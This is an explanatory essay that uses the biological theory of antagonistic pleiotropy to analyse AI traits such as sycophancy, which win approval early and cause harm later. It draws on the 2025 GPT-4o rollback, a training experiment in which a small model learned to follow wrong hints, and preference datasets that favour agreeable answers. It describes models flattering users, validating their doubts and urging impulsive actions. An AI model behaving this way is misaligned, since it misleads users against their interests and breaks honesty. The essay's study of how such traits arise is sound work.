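# Antagonistic pleiotropy as an analogy for AI traits that are rewarded early and costly later

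## What is antagonistic pleiotropy, and why compare AI traits with it?

Antagonistic pleiotropy is a theory in evolutionary biology about why animals age. Pleiotropy means that one gene has several effects, and it is antagonistic when some effects help the animal survive and reproduce while others harm it. In the theory, the help comes early in life and the harm comes late. Many animals die before the late effects appear, so those effects matter less to reproduction and the gene can spread despite the harm. Some traits of AI language models may have a similar history. For example, a chatbot might tell a user that a weak business plan is brilliant. The user is pleased and rates the answer highly, and the developer, who trains and picks models partly on such ratings, ends up with a model that flatters more. Flattery here means agreeing with or praising users at the expense of truth or their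 interests, which research papers call sycophancy. The harm comes later, when the plan fails or users find out that the praise is worthless.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it noticeably more eager to please, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with the product change over time. It added that desirable qualities, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects. This sounds much like antagonistic pleiotropy, but whether it is the same thing depends on details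 of both the AI and the biology that a loose comparison leaves out.

### How developers make, choose and replace a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, which developers set in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but is a poor assistant. The developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, many of which people wrote for this purpose.

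Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Some ratings come from checks a computer can run, such as whether a sum is right. Others come from preference feedback, meaning human or automated judgments of which response is better. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are one source of preference feedback.

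At this point a developer usually has more than one candidate version to choose from. It runs them on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), has staff try them out, and may run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users one of two versions of the product. The developer releases the version that does best and normally leaves its weights unchanged until replacing it, which can happen often. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates by early May 2025. A new version tends to resemble the old one because developers reuse the training data, scoring systems and methods that worked.

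Selection therefore acts on a model at several points, and much of it happens before release or soon after. For the reinforcement learning stage the word "selection" is more than a figure of speech. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treated every pair of a prompt and an answer as a member of a population. Each pair has a score s for some trait, say how flattering the answer is, and T is the average score, in which likely pairs count for more than unlikely ones. One training step multiplies the probability of each pair by a factor ω. The change in the average is then

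ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The first term is the covariance between an answer's score for the trait and the boost that training gives that answer. If training raises the probability of flattering answers more than that of others, average flattery rises. The second term covers changes in the scores. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, because a sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Biologists have known this formula since 1970 as the Price equation and use it to describe how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next.

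The same researchers then tested the Price equation on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint, for example that another person had suggested answer D, and rewarded it only for the correct answer. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. Each run had 100 training steps, with 16 new questions per step and eight answers to each. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions whose hints were all wrong. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, and the Price equation tracked the change closely. For a model that is bad at arithmetic, a hint that is right half the time is more reliable than a guess among four options, so agreeing with the hint tended to earn reward during training. A half-billion-parameter model doing arithmetic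 is limited evidence, but the experiment shows how a habit of deferring to the user can grow under a reward for something else.

The Price equation gives the change over one training step. It doesn't distinguish early effects from late ones, so it leaves out what a trait does a year after release. To account for those later effects, we have to go back to the biology of ageing.

### The puzzle of senescence

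Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, began by pointing out how odd it is that a complex animal can build itself from a single cell and then fail at what looks like the much simpler job of maintaining what it has built. Senescence is the decline in survival and reproduction with age. Other things being equal, an animal that declined more slowly would leave more offspring, so selection ought to lengthen life, yet senescence is widespread.

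Williams rejected two earlier explanations of senescence. In the late nineteenth century, August Weismann had proposed that selection produced a special death mechanism to remove worn-out individuals for the good of the species. Williams objected that wild animals hardly ever live long enough to die of such a mechanism, that decades of research had failed to find one, and that it was hard to see how selection could produce it. Alex Comfort, who wrote the standard book on ageing at the time, argued that selection cannot act on senescence at all because almost no wild animal becomes senile. Williams thought that this confused the process of senescence with its end state. A man in his thirties is not senile, but athletic records and life tables show that his decline is well under way, and those years surely matter to reproduction.

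Williams saw senescence as a harmful trait that selection opposes, so he reasoned that if it persists, some other force must favour it. He proposed that this force is a by-product of selection itself, which favours genes for their effects in youth and so also spreads their later effects.

### Four assumptions and a hypothetical gene

The theory needs four things. The first is a soma, a body that an individual must have in order to reproduce but no part of which passes to its offspring. Parents pass on only the germ line, the hereditary material, so a body can deteriorate while copies of its genes survive in younger bodies. Williams illustrated this with a flatworm, *Stenostomum*, which reproduces by dividing crosswise. The front piece keeps most of the specialised tissue and buds off a small, largely undifferentiated tail piece. A biologist who followed both kinds of piece over successive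 divisions found that most lines of tail pieces survived for long periods. The lines of front pieces, each effectively one ageing body giving off buds, all died out.

Second, natural selection must act on alternative alleles, the different versions of a gene that compete in a population. This is a standard part of Darwinian theory.

The third assumption, which gives the theory its name, is that some genes have opposite effects on fitness at different ages or, as Williams put it, in different somatic environments. His wording is more exact because the body around the gene changes with age while the gene stays the same. He admitted that convincing examples were hard to find, since biologists seldom knew the total survival value of a gene in the wild, let alone its value at each stage of life. His best examples were two fruit fly mutations, *black* and *speck*, which lengthened the lives of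 laboratory males but were rare in nature. He inferred that the normal versions of those genes must confer some advantage earlier in life. The evidence for this inference was thin, and experiments on the point came later.

The fourth assumption is that the probability of reproducing at a given adult age, as estimated from the start of life, falls with that age. This would be true even without senescence, so the assumption does not presuppose what it is meant to explain. Peter Medawar, a British zoologist, had already shown this in *An Unsolved Problem of Biology*, a lecture given in 1951, published in 1952 and reprinted in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*. He asked his audience to imagine a laboratory with 1,000 test-tubes that never become more fragile. Accidents break 10% of them each month, and a steward buys replacements. After some years the stock settles into a steady pattern, with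 100 tubes in their first month, 90 in their second, 81 in their third and so on. Old tubes are scarce only because they have had more chances to be dropped.

Suppose the tubes also reproduce, at the same rate at every age. A year-old tube is as fertile as a new one, but year-old tubes as a group contribute less to the next generation because there are fewer of them. An inborn defect that makes every tube shatter at five years hardly matters, since fewer than one tube in five hundred lasts that long. If the defect acts at one year, which about a quarter of the tubes reach, it is serious but not disastrous. If it acts at one month, it is catastrophic. Selection therefore weakens with age even in a population whose members don't deteriorate, as long as hazards kill some of them.

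To show how the assumptions work together, Williams imagined a mutation that affects the deposit of calcium. In a growing animal, it improves the hardening of bone. Later, in a different somatic environment, the same gene causes calcium to build up in the connective tissue of the arteries and stiffen them. Whether the gene spreads depends on how much each effect counts, which Williams expressed in a formula.

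### The formula

He started from a model by the geneticist Sewall Wright, in which one multiplies together the advantages and disadvantages of a gene's separate effects. Williams split each effect into two parts:

W = (1 + m₁p₁)(1 + m₂p₂) ... (1 + mₙpₙ)

W measures how well the gene does compared with its alternative. The gene spreads if W is above 1 and becomes rarer if W is below 1. Each m is the size of one effect, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm. Each p is that effect's selection weight, which is the share of an individual's total chance of reproducing that the effect can still influence.

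The value of p depends on whether the effect changes survival or fertility, and at what age. An effect on survival before the animal can reproduce has p = 1, because all of its reproduction still lies ahead. From maturity onwards p falls, because an effect on survival can alter only the reproduction that comes after it. An effect on fertility alone has a still smaller p, because it changes reproduction only while it lasts.

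In an invented example, a gene raises fitness by 10% in youth and lowers it by 50% late in life. Each effect is weighted by p, the share of the total chance of reproducing that remains, which is 1 in youth and 0.1 late in life. The early factor is therefore 1.10 and the late factor is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Their product is 1.045, which is above 1, so the gene spreads even though the harm is five times the size of the benefit. If the same harm begins earlier, at p = 0.25, the product is 1.10 × 0.875 = 0.9625, which is below 1, so the gene does not spread.

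| Selection weight of the late harm (p) | Late factor (1 − 0.5p) | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 1.0725 | spreads |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.045 | spreads |
| 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.001 | roughly breaks even |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.9625 | dwindles |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 | dwindles fast |

Setting 1.10 × (1 − 0.5p) equal to 1 gives the break-even point, p ≈ 0.18. In general, a gene with an early gain g at full weight and a late loss L spreads as long as p is below g / (L(1 + g)). Even a gene that causes certain death later (L = 1) can spread if it gives a 10% early gain and less than about 9% of the chance of reproducing still lies ahead.

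In Medawar's test-tube example, 10% of the tubes break each month, so the share of a tube's expected reproduction that lies beyond a given age is 0.9 raised to that age in months. That share falls to 0.18 at about sixteen months, so a 10% gain in youth outweighs a 50% loss that begins any later. Medawar compared a population that breeds at 10% a month and never ages with one that breeds at 11% a month but whose tubes all burst at the age of two. The second population grows faster. Williams's formula gives the same result. At 24 months the remaining share is about 0.08, and 1.10 × (1 − 0.08) is 1.012, so the tubes that burst have a slight advantage.

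Williams wrote that selection is "biased in favor of youth over old age" wherever the two conflict. He credited Medawar with reaching that conclusion first, by a somewhat different route. Medawar had also mentioned pleiotropy, but said he had no time to go into it. Williams centred the theory on genes with two opposite effects and added a way to calculate their net effect.

### Two things that follow

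Senescence therefore makes it easier for more senescence to evolve. Selection on a new gene depends on the population's current pattern of survival and reproduction, and genes that cause senescence change that pattern. Suppose that 20% of an animal's expected reproduction comes after a certain age. A gene with a 10% early gain and a 50% loss from that age onwards has W = 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99, so it does not spread. A different gene with the same late loss but a 20% early gain has W = 1.08 and becomes established. It halves reproduction after that age, so the late share drops from 20 parts in 100 to 10 parts in 90, or about 11%. The first gene would now have a W of about 1.04 and could spread. Ordinary deaths also reduce the late share, which is enough to start the process, so Williams did not need to assume any senescence at the outset.

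The other consequence is that selection also acts against senescence, because senescence is harmful. Once the bone gene is common, any other gene that keeps calcium out of the arteries has an advantage. The population may therefore keep the strong bones and gradually lose much of the arterial damage. It will not lose all of it, because selection against the damage weakens as the damage shrinks. In the example with p = 0.1, the late harm reduces W by 5%. When suppressor genes have removed nine-tenths of that harm, the remainder reduces W by only 0.5%, and a further suppressor with even a 1% drawback of its own in youth will not spread. Williams wrote that "complete suppression would probably never be realized." The rate at which a species ages is then a balance between selection for early vigour, which brings late harm with it, and selection that reduces or postpones that harm.

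In Williams's theory, selection keeps favoring changes that reduce the late harm, so the harm observed at any moment is what remains. This second consequence is easy to forget when borrowing the theory, and people often describe the late harm as simply the result of the early benefit.

### Mutation accumulation, the rival theory

Late harm can also persist without any early benefit. Mutations arise all the time, and most of those that have an effect are harmful. If a mutation does its damage only at an age few animals reach, selection is too weak to remove it, and such mutations build up over many generations. This process is called mutation accumulation, and the idea also goes back to Medawar's lecture. He pointed to the spontaneous tumours and degenerative diseases that laboratory mice develop at ages wild mice seldom or never reach.

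Part of the inspiration was Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system. Austad and Hoffman (2018), in *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?*, explain why selection has not eliminated the gene, even though a single copy is enough to cause the disease and the disease always kills. It typically strikes during or after the years in which people have children, when many carriers have already passed the gene on. Medawar saw that the same logic could apply to ageing as a whole.

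Williams's formula shows how mutation accumulation differs from antagonistic pleiotropy. A mutation that halves fitness at p = 0.001, and does nothing else, has W = 0.9995. Selection against it is so weak that new mutations can replace what selection removes. A gene with antagonistic pleiotropy has W above 1, so selection spreads it. An animal without the harmful mutation loses nothing in youth under mutation accumulation, whereas under Williams's theory it loses the gene's early benefit. He therefore predicted that breeding for long life should produce less vigorous young. An AI fault that nobody tested for may look the same in use as one that the tests rewarded, but only the second resembles antagonistic pleiotropy.

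Biologists regard the two theories as compatible, and a population can have genes of both kinds. Both theories are still in use. The Leibniz Association's *In the shadow of selection*, which presents a new review article on the evolution of ageing, names them as the two key genetic mechanisms. Flatt and Partridge (2018), in *Horizons in the evolution of aging*, reported that selection does not always weaken with age, which qualifies the fourth assumption. A reassessment sixty years after Williams's paper, summarised in The Evolution and Medicine Review, found six of his predictions mostly supported and three, all about the timing of senescence, unsupported. His core idea that selection can favour early benefits despite later harm has held up better than his account of exactly when the decline should begin.

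### Williams's warning about artifacts

This report applies Williams's theory to machines, but Williams opened his paper by criticizing people who compared organisms with machines. He thought the most harmful of the obsolete ideas about ageing was that senescence is like the "wearing out" of human artifacts. He argued that an artifact is static. It keeps the same material throughout its existence, breaks down mechanically, and can be repaired mechanically. An organism builds itself and constantly exchanges material with its surroundings, even in its bones. Williams accepted that some body parts literally wear down. Friction wears down human teeth as it does tools, but it also wears down skin, which the body replaces. He therefore considered the failure to grow new teeth, rather than the wear itself, to be senescence.

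His warning was for biologists, but it also limits what one can claim about AI. A language model is an artifact, and it does not even wear out. Its weights are the same a year after release as when the developer shipped them. If the model serves people worse by then, either the developer has changed something or the conditions in which it is used have changed. For example, users may have come to rely on it, or may be giving it work that nobody tested it for. Neither change is decay, and a model that has only fallen behind newer ones is not senescent in Williams's sense. His formula applies to AI more easily than the picture of an ageing body does, because it requires only that a trait have effects at different times and that selection weight those effects differently. Medawar, after all, made his case with test-tubes that he assumed did not become more fragile with age.

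## What would count as a case, in animals and in AI?

Williams had to invent his bone gene because in 1957 nobody could point to a real gene that helped early and harmed late. Biologists can now weaken or delete a single gene and follow the animal for the rest of its life, so they can test the theory by checking whether mutations that lengthen life also harm the animal in some way in youth. Such mutations usually should, because otherwise they would probably have spread long ago and become the normal versions of their genes.

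### Changing one gene at a time

The best-known example is *daf-2*, a gene in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* that codes for a receptor protein that lets cells respond to insulin-like signals. Mutations that weaken the receptor without destroying it can double the worm's lifespan, and the mutants stay vigorous. Jenkins, McColl and Lithgow (2004), in *Fitness cost of extended lifespan in Caenorhabditis elegans*, let natural selection act on such mutants in the laboratory and found that their fitness was much lower than their healthy appearance suggested. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* attributes this to a small loss of fertility early in life that earlier researchers had missed. In competition with normal worms, *daf-2* mutants died out within four generations on a constant food supply and within three when food came in pulses.

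In *A Demographic Analysis of the Fitness Cost of Extended Longevity*, Chen, Senturk and colleagues (2007) recorded survival and reproduction in 1,000 normal worms and in two long-lived mutant strains. The *daf-2* mutants lived 111% longer on average but reproduced 18% less over their lives (other estimates of the loss run up to 23%). Chen and colleagues traced this disadvantage to the first six or seven days of life, as Williams's theory requires. The other strain, with a mutation in the gene *clk-1*, lived only 27% longer but reproduced 44% less.

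Lower fertility alone does not seem enough to explain the extinctions. After four generations with an 18% shortfall, the mutants should still have been nearly half as common, relative to normal worms, as they were at the start (0.82⁴ ≈ 0.45). Living alongside normal worms presumably exposed weaknesses that don't show up in a count of offspring.

The harm a mutation does also depends on the environment. Worms with a weakened *age-1*, a gene in the same signalling pathway, live 65% longer. With plentiful food they competed equally well with normal worms, but when food came and went they quickly died out. In *Stressful environments can indirectly select for increased longevity*, Savory, Benton and colleagues (2014) periodically exposed mixed populations to high temperatures while keeping food plentiful, and found that the long-lived worms had the higher fitness. So a biologist can call a mutation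 harmful only in a particular environment, and the environment in which the gene evolved matters most.

Few experiments get close to that environment. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* describes one that used mice without the protein p66shc. In the laboratory, these mice resist obesity and hardening of the arteries. Researchers released them with normal mice into a large outdoor enclosure in western Russia for 13 months. The number of normal mice nearly tripled, while the number without the protein fell to about a quarter. Further tests suggested that the mice without p66shc coped worse with cold and hunger, had fewer young and looked after them less well.

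One gene can cause an early benefit and a late harm even when the two can be separated. Maklakov and Chapman (2019), in *Evolution of ageing as a tangle of trade-offs*, discuss an experiment in which researchers let worms grow up with *daf-2* fully active and turned it down only at maturity. These worms gained as much extra life as worms whose *daf-2* was turned down from the start, and their reproduction did not suffer. The late harm seems to arise because the gene stays at a level of activity that suits a growing worm, not because youthful fertility uses up something the older worm needs. Maklakov and Chapman still count the normal version of *daf-2* as a case of antagonistic pleiotropy. That seems right, since a worm outside the laboratory that inherits the gene gets both effects.

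### Forty-nine strains of yeast

A gene may be famous because it is unusual, so Delaney (2012), in *Elucidation of the molecular pathways of lifespan extension by dietary restriction*, tested 49 long-lived yeast strains. Of these, 48 lacked a single gene and one had an extra copy of a gene. Lifespan here means the number of daughter cells a yeast cell produces before it stops dividing. Delaney mixed each strain with normal yeast in roughly equal numbers and put the mixture through three cycles of growth and starvation, each a week long. The long-lived strain's share of the mixture fell significantly in 32 of the 49 cases (65%).

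Deleting a gene often does damage whether or not it lengthens life, so this figure needs a comparison. Delaney put 20 randomly chosen deletion strains through the same competition, and only two fell below an eighth of their starting ratio to normal cells, compared with 25 of the 49 long-lived strains. Deletions that lengthen life in yeast thus tend to harm a strain's ability to compete more than random deletions do.

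The disadvantage also came early in life, as the theory predicts. In the 32 losing strains, mother cells produced fewer daughters than normal cells during roughly their first four rounds of budding, and then the difference disappeared. Three of the slow-growing strains did better than normal cells late in life.

Delaney used a simulation to show why a longer life does not make up for the slow start. Over 40 rounds of division, doubling a strain's lifespan from 26 daughters to 52 makes almost no difference to its numbers. But slowing its division from 90 minutes to 100 leaves it outnumbered by about 16 to 1, because it divides only 36 times in the 3,600 minutes a normal strain takes to divide 40 times. As with the test-tubes in Medawar's laboratory, few cells in a growing culture are old. About half are newly budded and a tiny fraction are old enough to have budded many times, so what a cell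 does at its twentieth budding hardly affects the total.

The remaining 17 strains lived longer with no measurable disadvantage. Perhaps slowing ageing can have no drawback, or perhaps the competition left out something that matters to wild yeast, such as the ability to form spores. Delaney noted that existing records list reduced spore formation for 14 of the 49 long-lived strains, compared with 4 of 50 random strains.

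Other yeast studies also found long life without an obvious trade-off. *Empirical verification of evolutionary theories of aging* reported that three long-lived mutants grew, mated and formed spores as well as normal yeast when each strain grew alone. The researchers concluded that this refuted every theory in which ageing is a by-product of selection and supported programmed ageing, an idea close to Weismann's death mechanism. Three strains are too few to support that conclusion, and the *daf-2* worms show how healthy a mutant can look until it has to compete. *Defining molecular basis for longevity traits in natural yeast isolates* found that longer life in wild strains did not necessarily come with a significant loss of fitness, though the researchers admitted that fitness is hard to compare across strains. The trade-off looks common in yeast, but there is no good reason to call it universal.

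### Breeding from old flies

Another kind of experiment changes the selection rather than altering genes directly. If researchers breed only from fruit flies that are still alive and fertile at a late age, an effect that appears shortly before that age matters as much to reproduction as one that appears in youth, so its selection weight rises to 1. By Williams's prediction, the flies should evolve longer lives and lose some of their early vigour.

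Selection experiments in fruit flies generally show a trade-off between long life and early reproduction. *Evolution of longevity improves immunity in Drosophila* describes one that has run for more than 35 years, in which the selected flies live about 40–50% longer than unselected ones and produce fewer offspring early in life.

In a similar experiment in 1992, flies from the late-breeding lines lived longer but reproduced just as well when young. Their disadvantage appeared to be at the larval stage, when they competed less well than larvae from the early-breeding lines. Partridge, Prowse and Pignatelli (1999), in *Another set of responses and correlated responses to selection*, repeated the work with a design that avoided some of the earlier difficulties. This time early fertility did decline, and the larvae competed equally well. However, the long-lived flies were no more fertile late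 in life than the others, although the researchers had selected for late reproduction.

Most of these results support Williams's theory, but they also show how it can become too easy to defend. When fertility does not fall, a defender can look at the larvae, then at resistance to starvation, and so on until some harm turns up. In *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* Austad and Hoffman wrote that they would not be surprised if most life-extending genes harmed some aspect of fitness. That is reasonable, but for any gene with no known harm it remains an expectation. In a stricter test, researchers would name the early benefit before measuring it.

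### Why human evidence counts for less

Researchers cannot delete people's genes or breed people for long life, so they look for patterns in existing populations. In *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases*, Xiang, Tanwar and colleagues (2025) did this in two ways, one of which was Mendelian randomization. Chance largely decides which of a parent's gene variants a child receives, so inheriting a variant that tends to delay menarche, a girl's first period, is a little like being randomly assigned to a later menarche. The researchers used 209 variants for age at menarche and 33 for age at first birth. Variants for later timing were associated with longer-lived parents, less frailty and lower risks of several diseases of old age.

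They then checked the pattern in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. They compared women whose periods began before 11 and who first gave birth before 21 with women whose periods began at 13–14 and who first gave birth at 26–30. The early group had about 1.9 times the odds of diabetes, 1.8 times the odds of heart failure and 4.4 times the odds of obesity.

These findings fit the theory, but they do not isolate a gene with two effects. Mendelian randomization normally assumes that the variants influence disease only through the timing of menarche or childbirth. A gene that affected the heart by a separate route would violate that assumption, and Williams's theory is about genes with several effects. Xiang and colleagues tested for such routes, and the association between early menarche and heart failure was no longer significant after they excluded variants related to body mass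 index. They also found, contrary to the theory, that women with three children had higher odds of reaching 80 than women with none, perhaps because healthier women are more likely to have several children.

Biologists had already argued over how much such studies prove. Byars and Voskarides objected when Austad and Hoffman left human evidence out of their 2018 review. In *Response to genes that improved fitness also cost modern humans* (2019), Austad and Hoffman answered that deliberately changing one gene establishes cause and effect, whereas human studies almost always rely on correlations. They considered any single human study "highly suggestive at best, but never compelling."

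Austad and Hoffman's example was a study of variants that raise the risk of coronary artery disease and also seem to help people reproduce. The study found signs of past selection near those variants and linked them to having more children in a modern, mostly white, middle-class population. Treating this as antagonistic pleiotropy requires assuming that the disease already struck our ancestors during their reproductive years and that the link with family size held for them too. Scans of Egyptian mummies, some of them 5,000 years old, had revealed calcified arteries, which makes the first assumption plausible. But the group that scanned the mummies also scanned the Tsimane, who live by subsistence in Bolivia, and found that only 1–2% of those aged 45 to 64 had enough calcification to put them at moderate or high risk. Austad and Hoffman praised the study as about the best anyone could do with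 the available data, but considered it weaker evidence than an experiment on a worm.

Xiang's team published six years after that exchange. Their use of inherited variants answers part of the criticism, since a disease in old age cannot change the genes a woman was born with. The answer is incomplete because nobody changed a gene and observed both effects.

Evidence about AI divides in much the same way. Outsiders mostly compare released models, which differ in size, data, training and much else, so a link between flattery and popularity across those models is only a correlation, like a pattern in the UK Biobank. A developer can do something closer to the yeast experiment by training two versions of a model that differ in one respect.

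### Four conditions for an AI trait

Any transfer of this theory to AI is a construction. Williams wrote about genes, and someone who wants to apply his reasoning to learned behaviour has to choose what plays the part of the gene. The most natural choice is a disposition, a learned tendency of a model to behave in a certain way across situations. The biology then suggests four conditions for a true case:

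1. One disposition produces both the early gain and the late cost.
2. The early gain makes the disposition more likely to win selection.
3. The late cost makes the disposition less likely to stay in use or to pass to later models.
4. The late cost appears after most selection is over.

The hardest condition to meet is that a single disposition must cause both the early gain and the late cost. In the worms, one mutation changed both lifespan and early fertility. The equivalent test for AI would be to weaken one disposition, say by removing the reward that taught it, and see whether the gain and the cost both shrink. But a disposition has no clear boundaries. It depends on very many weights that also serve other purposes, so a change meant to reduce flattery may also alter a model's tone, accuracy and willingness to refuse. One remedy, suggested by Delaney's random deletions, is to make unrelated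 changes of similar size and check that they have smaller effects. The gain and the cost do not have to be inseparable, since researchers separated them in *daf-2* and the gene still counts as a case.

A late fault without an early gain that affects selection is closer to mutation accumulation. Users' liking for a disposition counts as such a gain only if it changes which answer, version or product wins. As with the yeast, the convincing test is a direct competition, because a model might score as well as its rival when each takes a benchmark separately and still lose when people see the two answers side by side. The test should also use the developer's own scoring method, since the worms with a weakened *age-1* won or lost depending on whether the researchers varied the heat or the food.

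To count as a case, a gene or disposition must have a late effect that reduces its own chances of being passed on. Williams's formula counts only effects on fitness, so a gene that made an animal a nuisance to its neighbours would not qualify if the animal and its young did just as well. Similarly, a model's bad advice may do great harm to the person who follows it, but if the developer keeps the model and builds the next one in the same way, the disposition to give such advice does not qualify, however severe the harm.

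Finally, the cost has to come late relative to reproduction in animals, or to a developer's choices of version in AI. Chen and colleagues could date the worms' fertility loss to within a few days because they knew when each worm reproduced. For AI, one would need to know when a developer chose a version and when the harm became known. A harm that appears while most choices are still open has a high selection weight, so selection can act against it.

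The last two conditions are in some tension. If the harm comes too late to affect any choice, p is 0 and the harm doesn't count against the disposition. If it comes too soon, it outweighs the gain. A true case needs a p between 0 and the break-even point, and that range can be narrow, depending on the numbers.

The fly experiments suggest a test. Over several rounds, a developer could choose between versions of a model by how well users were doing six months later, ignoring first impressions. If a disposition trades late performance for early appeal, versions chosen this way should score worse on quick ratings. The developer would have to name those ratings beforehand, because if they did not fall, it would be too easy to search for another early score that did.

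### What "early" means at three levels

A model passes through selection in several places, and each has its own clock. The biological terms fit three of them in different ways.

| | Training run | Release decision | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | a disposition | a disposition | a disposition, or the training method behind it |
| Organism | one answer to one prompt | one candidate version of a model | one product |
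| Age | time since the model wrote the answer | time since training ended | time since launch |
| Reproduction | training makes similar answers more likely | the developer releases the version and reuses its data and methods | customers stay, income pays for successors, rivals imitate the product |
| "Early" means | before the scoring system rates the answer | before the developer chooses | before most customers decide whether to stay |

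In a training run, "early" may mean a few seconds. The population at this level consists of answers, as in the work of Soubki and colleagues. If a person prefers an answer whose advice fails a month later, the failure comes after the person's choice, which was the only event that counted as reproduction, so p is 0. A training run of this kind can supply the early gain but not the late harm, unless the developer asks users a month later how the advice worked out and trains on their replies.

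For the release decision, "early" usually means the days or weeks of testing before the developer picks a version. Selection continues after release, because the developer can still withdraw the version, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update after three days, or decide not to reuse its training data and scoring system in the next model. Problems that users report after release can therefore still affect selection. How much they affect it depends on whether the reports arrive before the developer decides how to train the next model.

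In the market, a harm that takes three months to appear may still count as early, because a company that pays for an AI product by the year has plenty of time to notice errors before it decides whether to renew. That decision affects the developer's income and, more slowly, the methods that rivals copy. Reproduction is a looser notion here than in the other two columns, since a product can keep its customers for reasons unrelated to a given disposition, such as price or the trouble of switching.

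The same harm can thus be late at one level and early at another, so saying that flattery or confident guessing is rewarded early is incomplete without saying at which level of selection. The levels also differ in how closely they resemble biology. A training step changes probabilities by a fixed rule, whereas at release people choose deliberately, which is more like selective breeding. None of the three levels has an obvious counterpart to the soma, the ageing body.

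### An invented update

Suppose a developer trains an update with a new disposition, and doing well in tests makes the disposition 4% more likely than the alternative to be carried into later models. Some time after release, problems emerge that cut its remaining chances by 30%. Suppose also that ten equally important decisions determine whether the disposition lasts, such as which version to keep after training, which one to release, and whose data to reuse. The selection weight of the problems is the share of those decisions still to be made when the problems emerge.

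If one of the ten decisions remains, p is 0.1. The late factor is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97, and the product is 1.04 × 0.97 = 1.009, so the disposition spreads. If two remain, p is 0.2, the late factor is 0.94 and the product is 0.978, so the disposition becomes less common. The break-even point is about 0.13. Over twenty rounds of selection, the disposition would become about 19% more common relative to the alternative in the first case and about 36% less common in the second. The harm is equally severe in both cases, and they differ only in that the developer learns of it one decision sooner in the second.

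The result is just as sensitive to the size of the early gain. If the true gain is 3% rather than 4%, then even with p = 0.1 the product is 1.03 × 0.97 = 0.9991, slightly below 1, so an error of one percentage point in the tests would reverse the prediction. With figures this close to break-even, the formula is better for showing which quantities matter than for forecasting what will happen to a particular disposition.

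The same update can also fare differently at each level. Suppose the problems emerge one month after a user receives an answer, and the 4% and 30% are the same at every level for simplicity. In the training run, p is 0 and the product is 1.04. At the release decision, with p = 0.1, it is 1.009. In a market where customers renew yearly, perhaps 60% of the selection is still to come after a month, which gives 1.04 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.85. Training favours the disposition, the release decision barely favours it, and the market selects strongly against it. A developer that watched only its training scores would consider the update a success, while one that waited for renewals would see that it was losing customers but would still have to work out which of the system's many dispositions was to blame.

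## Is flattery rewarded early and costly later?

The last example assumed a gain and a loss, but for a real disposition researchers have to measure both. They have made a good start on measuring the gain from flattery, with several experiments showing how much approval a flattering model wins in a first conversation. Evidence of a later loss to the model is much harder to find.

### How preference feedback comes to reward agreement

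A person who rates an AI answer often has little information beyond the answer itself. Suppose a user writes that her landlord has broken the law and asks for help with an angry letter. One answer supports her, while another suggests she may have misread her contract. A rater who doesn't know tenancy law can't tell which is right, but the supportive answer is nicer to read. If raters pick agreeable answers even slightly more often for that reason, training on their ratings will make the model more likely to agree with users.

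*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provided the best-known early evidence for this explanation when it found flattery in five AI assistants. According to the summary in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), models changed correct answers when users challenged them and gave kinder feedback on work that users claimed as their own. Human preference data could also favour answers that agreed with the user even when they were no more truthful.

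*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), measured how often the answer people preferred was also the more agreeable one in three large collections of human judgments. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful answer. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of an open website that compares models, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. An AI judge scored each answer's agreeableness from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses what the user said).

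| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. This preference is weak, and some of it is appropriate, because a model should agree with a user who is right. The judge also labelled whether each user's claim was valid, and for valid factual claims the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement.

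Some preference data does reward flattery. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the preference for agreement over pushback was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the answer that pushed back. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to ordinary use, because its voters are real users who can ask what they like. Whether preference feedback rewards flattery therefore depends a good deal on who gives the feedback and on the topic.

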